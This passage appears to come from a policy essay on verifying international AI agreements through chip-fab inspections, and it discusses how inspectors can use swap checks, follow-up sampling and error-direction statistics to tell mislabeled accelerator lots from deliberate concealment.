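When inspectors find an accelerator lot recorded as phone processors, they can check whether a clerk swapped two lot numbers by looking for a phone-processor lot recorded as accelerators. A swap would leave the total number of accelerator lots correct. If inspectors can't find the second lot, the fab has made more accelerators than it declared, which a swap can't explain.

A second sample can help distinguish an isolated error from a scheme. Suppose inspectors find one leading-edge lot in the 28 nm stratum and then run the cheap check on another 561 lots there. If the first was one of 20 mislabeled lots, they have about a 98% chance of finding at least one more. If they find none, an isolated error becomes more plausible, though they still have to account for the first lot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes employee interviews as part of fab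 inspections, and they would be useful here because several people would have handled the lot.

Inspectors should also record whether each misplaced lot was put in a stratum that they sample more heavily or less heavily than the correct one. Careless staff will probably make both kinds of error. If accidental errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance that eight misplaced lots would all end up in less heavily sampled strata would be one in 256. However, honest errors may not be so evenly balanced, because a fab's software might fill in an old process flow by default, so this pattern would justify more checks but would not prove cheating.

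An operator could try to exploit this patience by making hundreds of harmless errors, leaving inspectors less time for the lots that mattered. The IAEA's glossary lists a significant departure from the agreed recording system as a possible anomaly, even if no material is missing. Fab inspectors could adopt the same principle and raise the sampling fractions, at the fab's expense, until its records improved.
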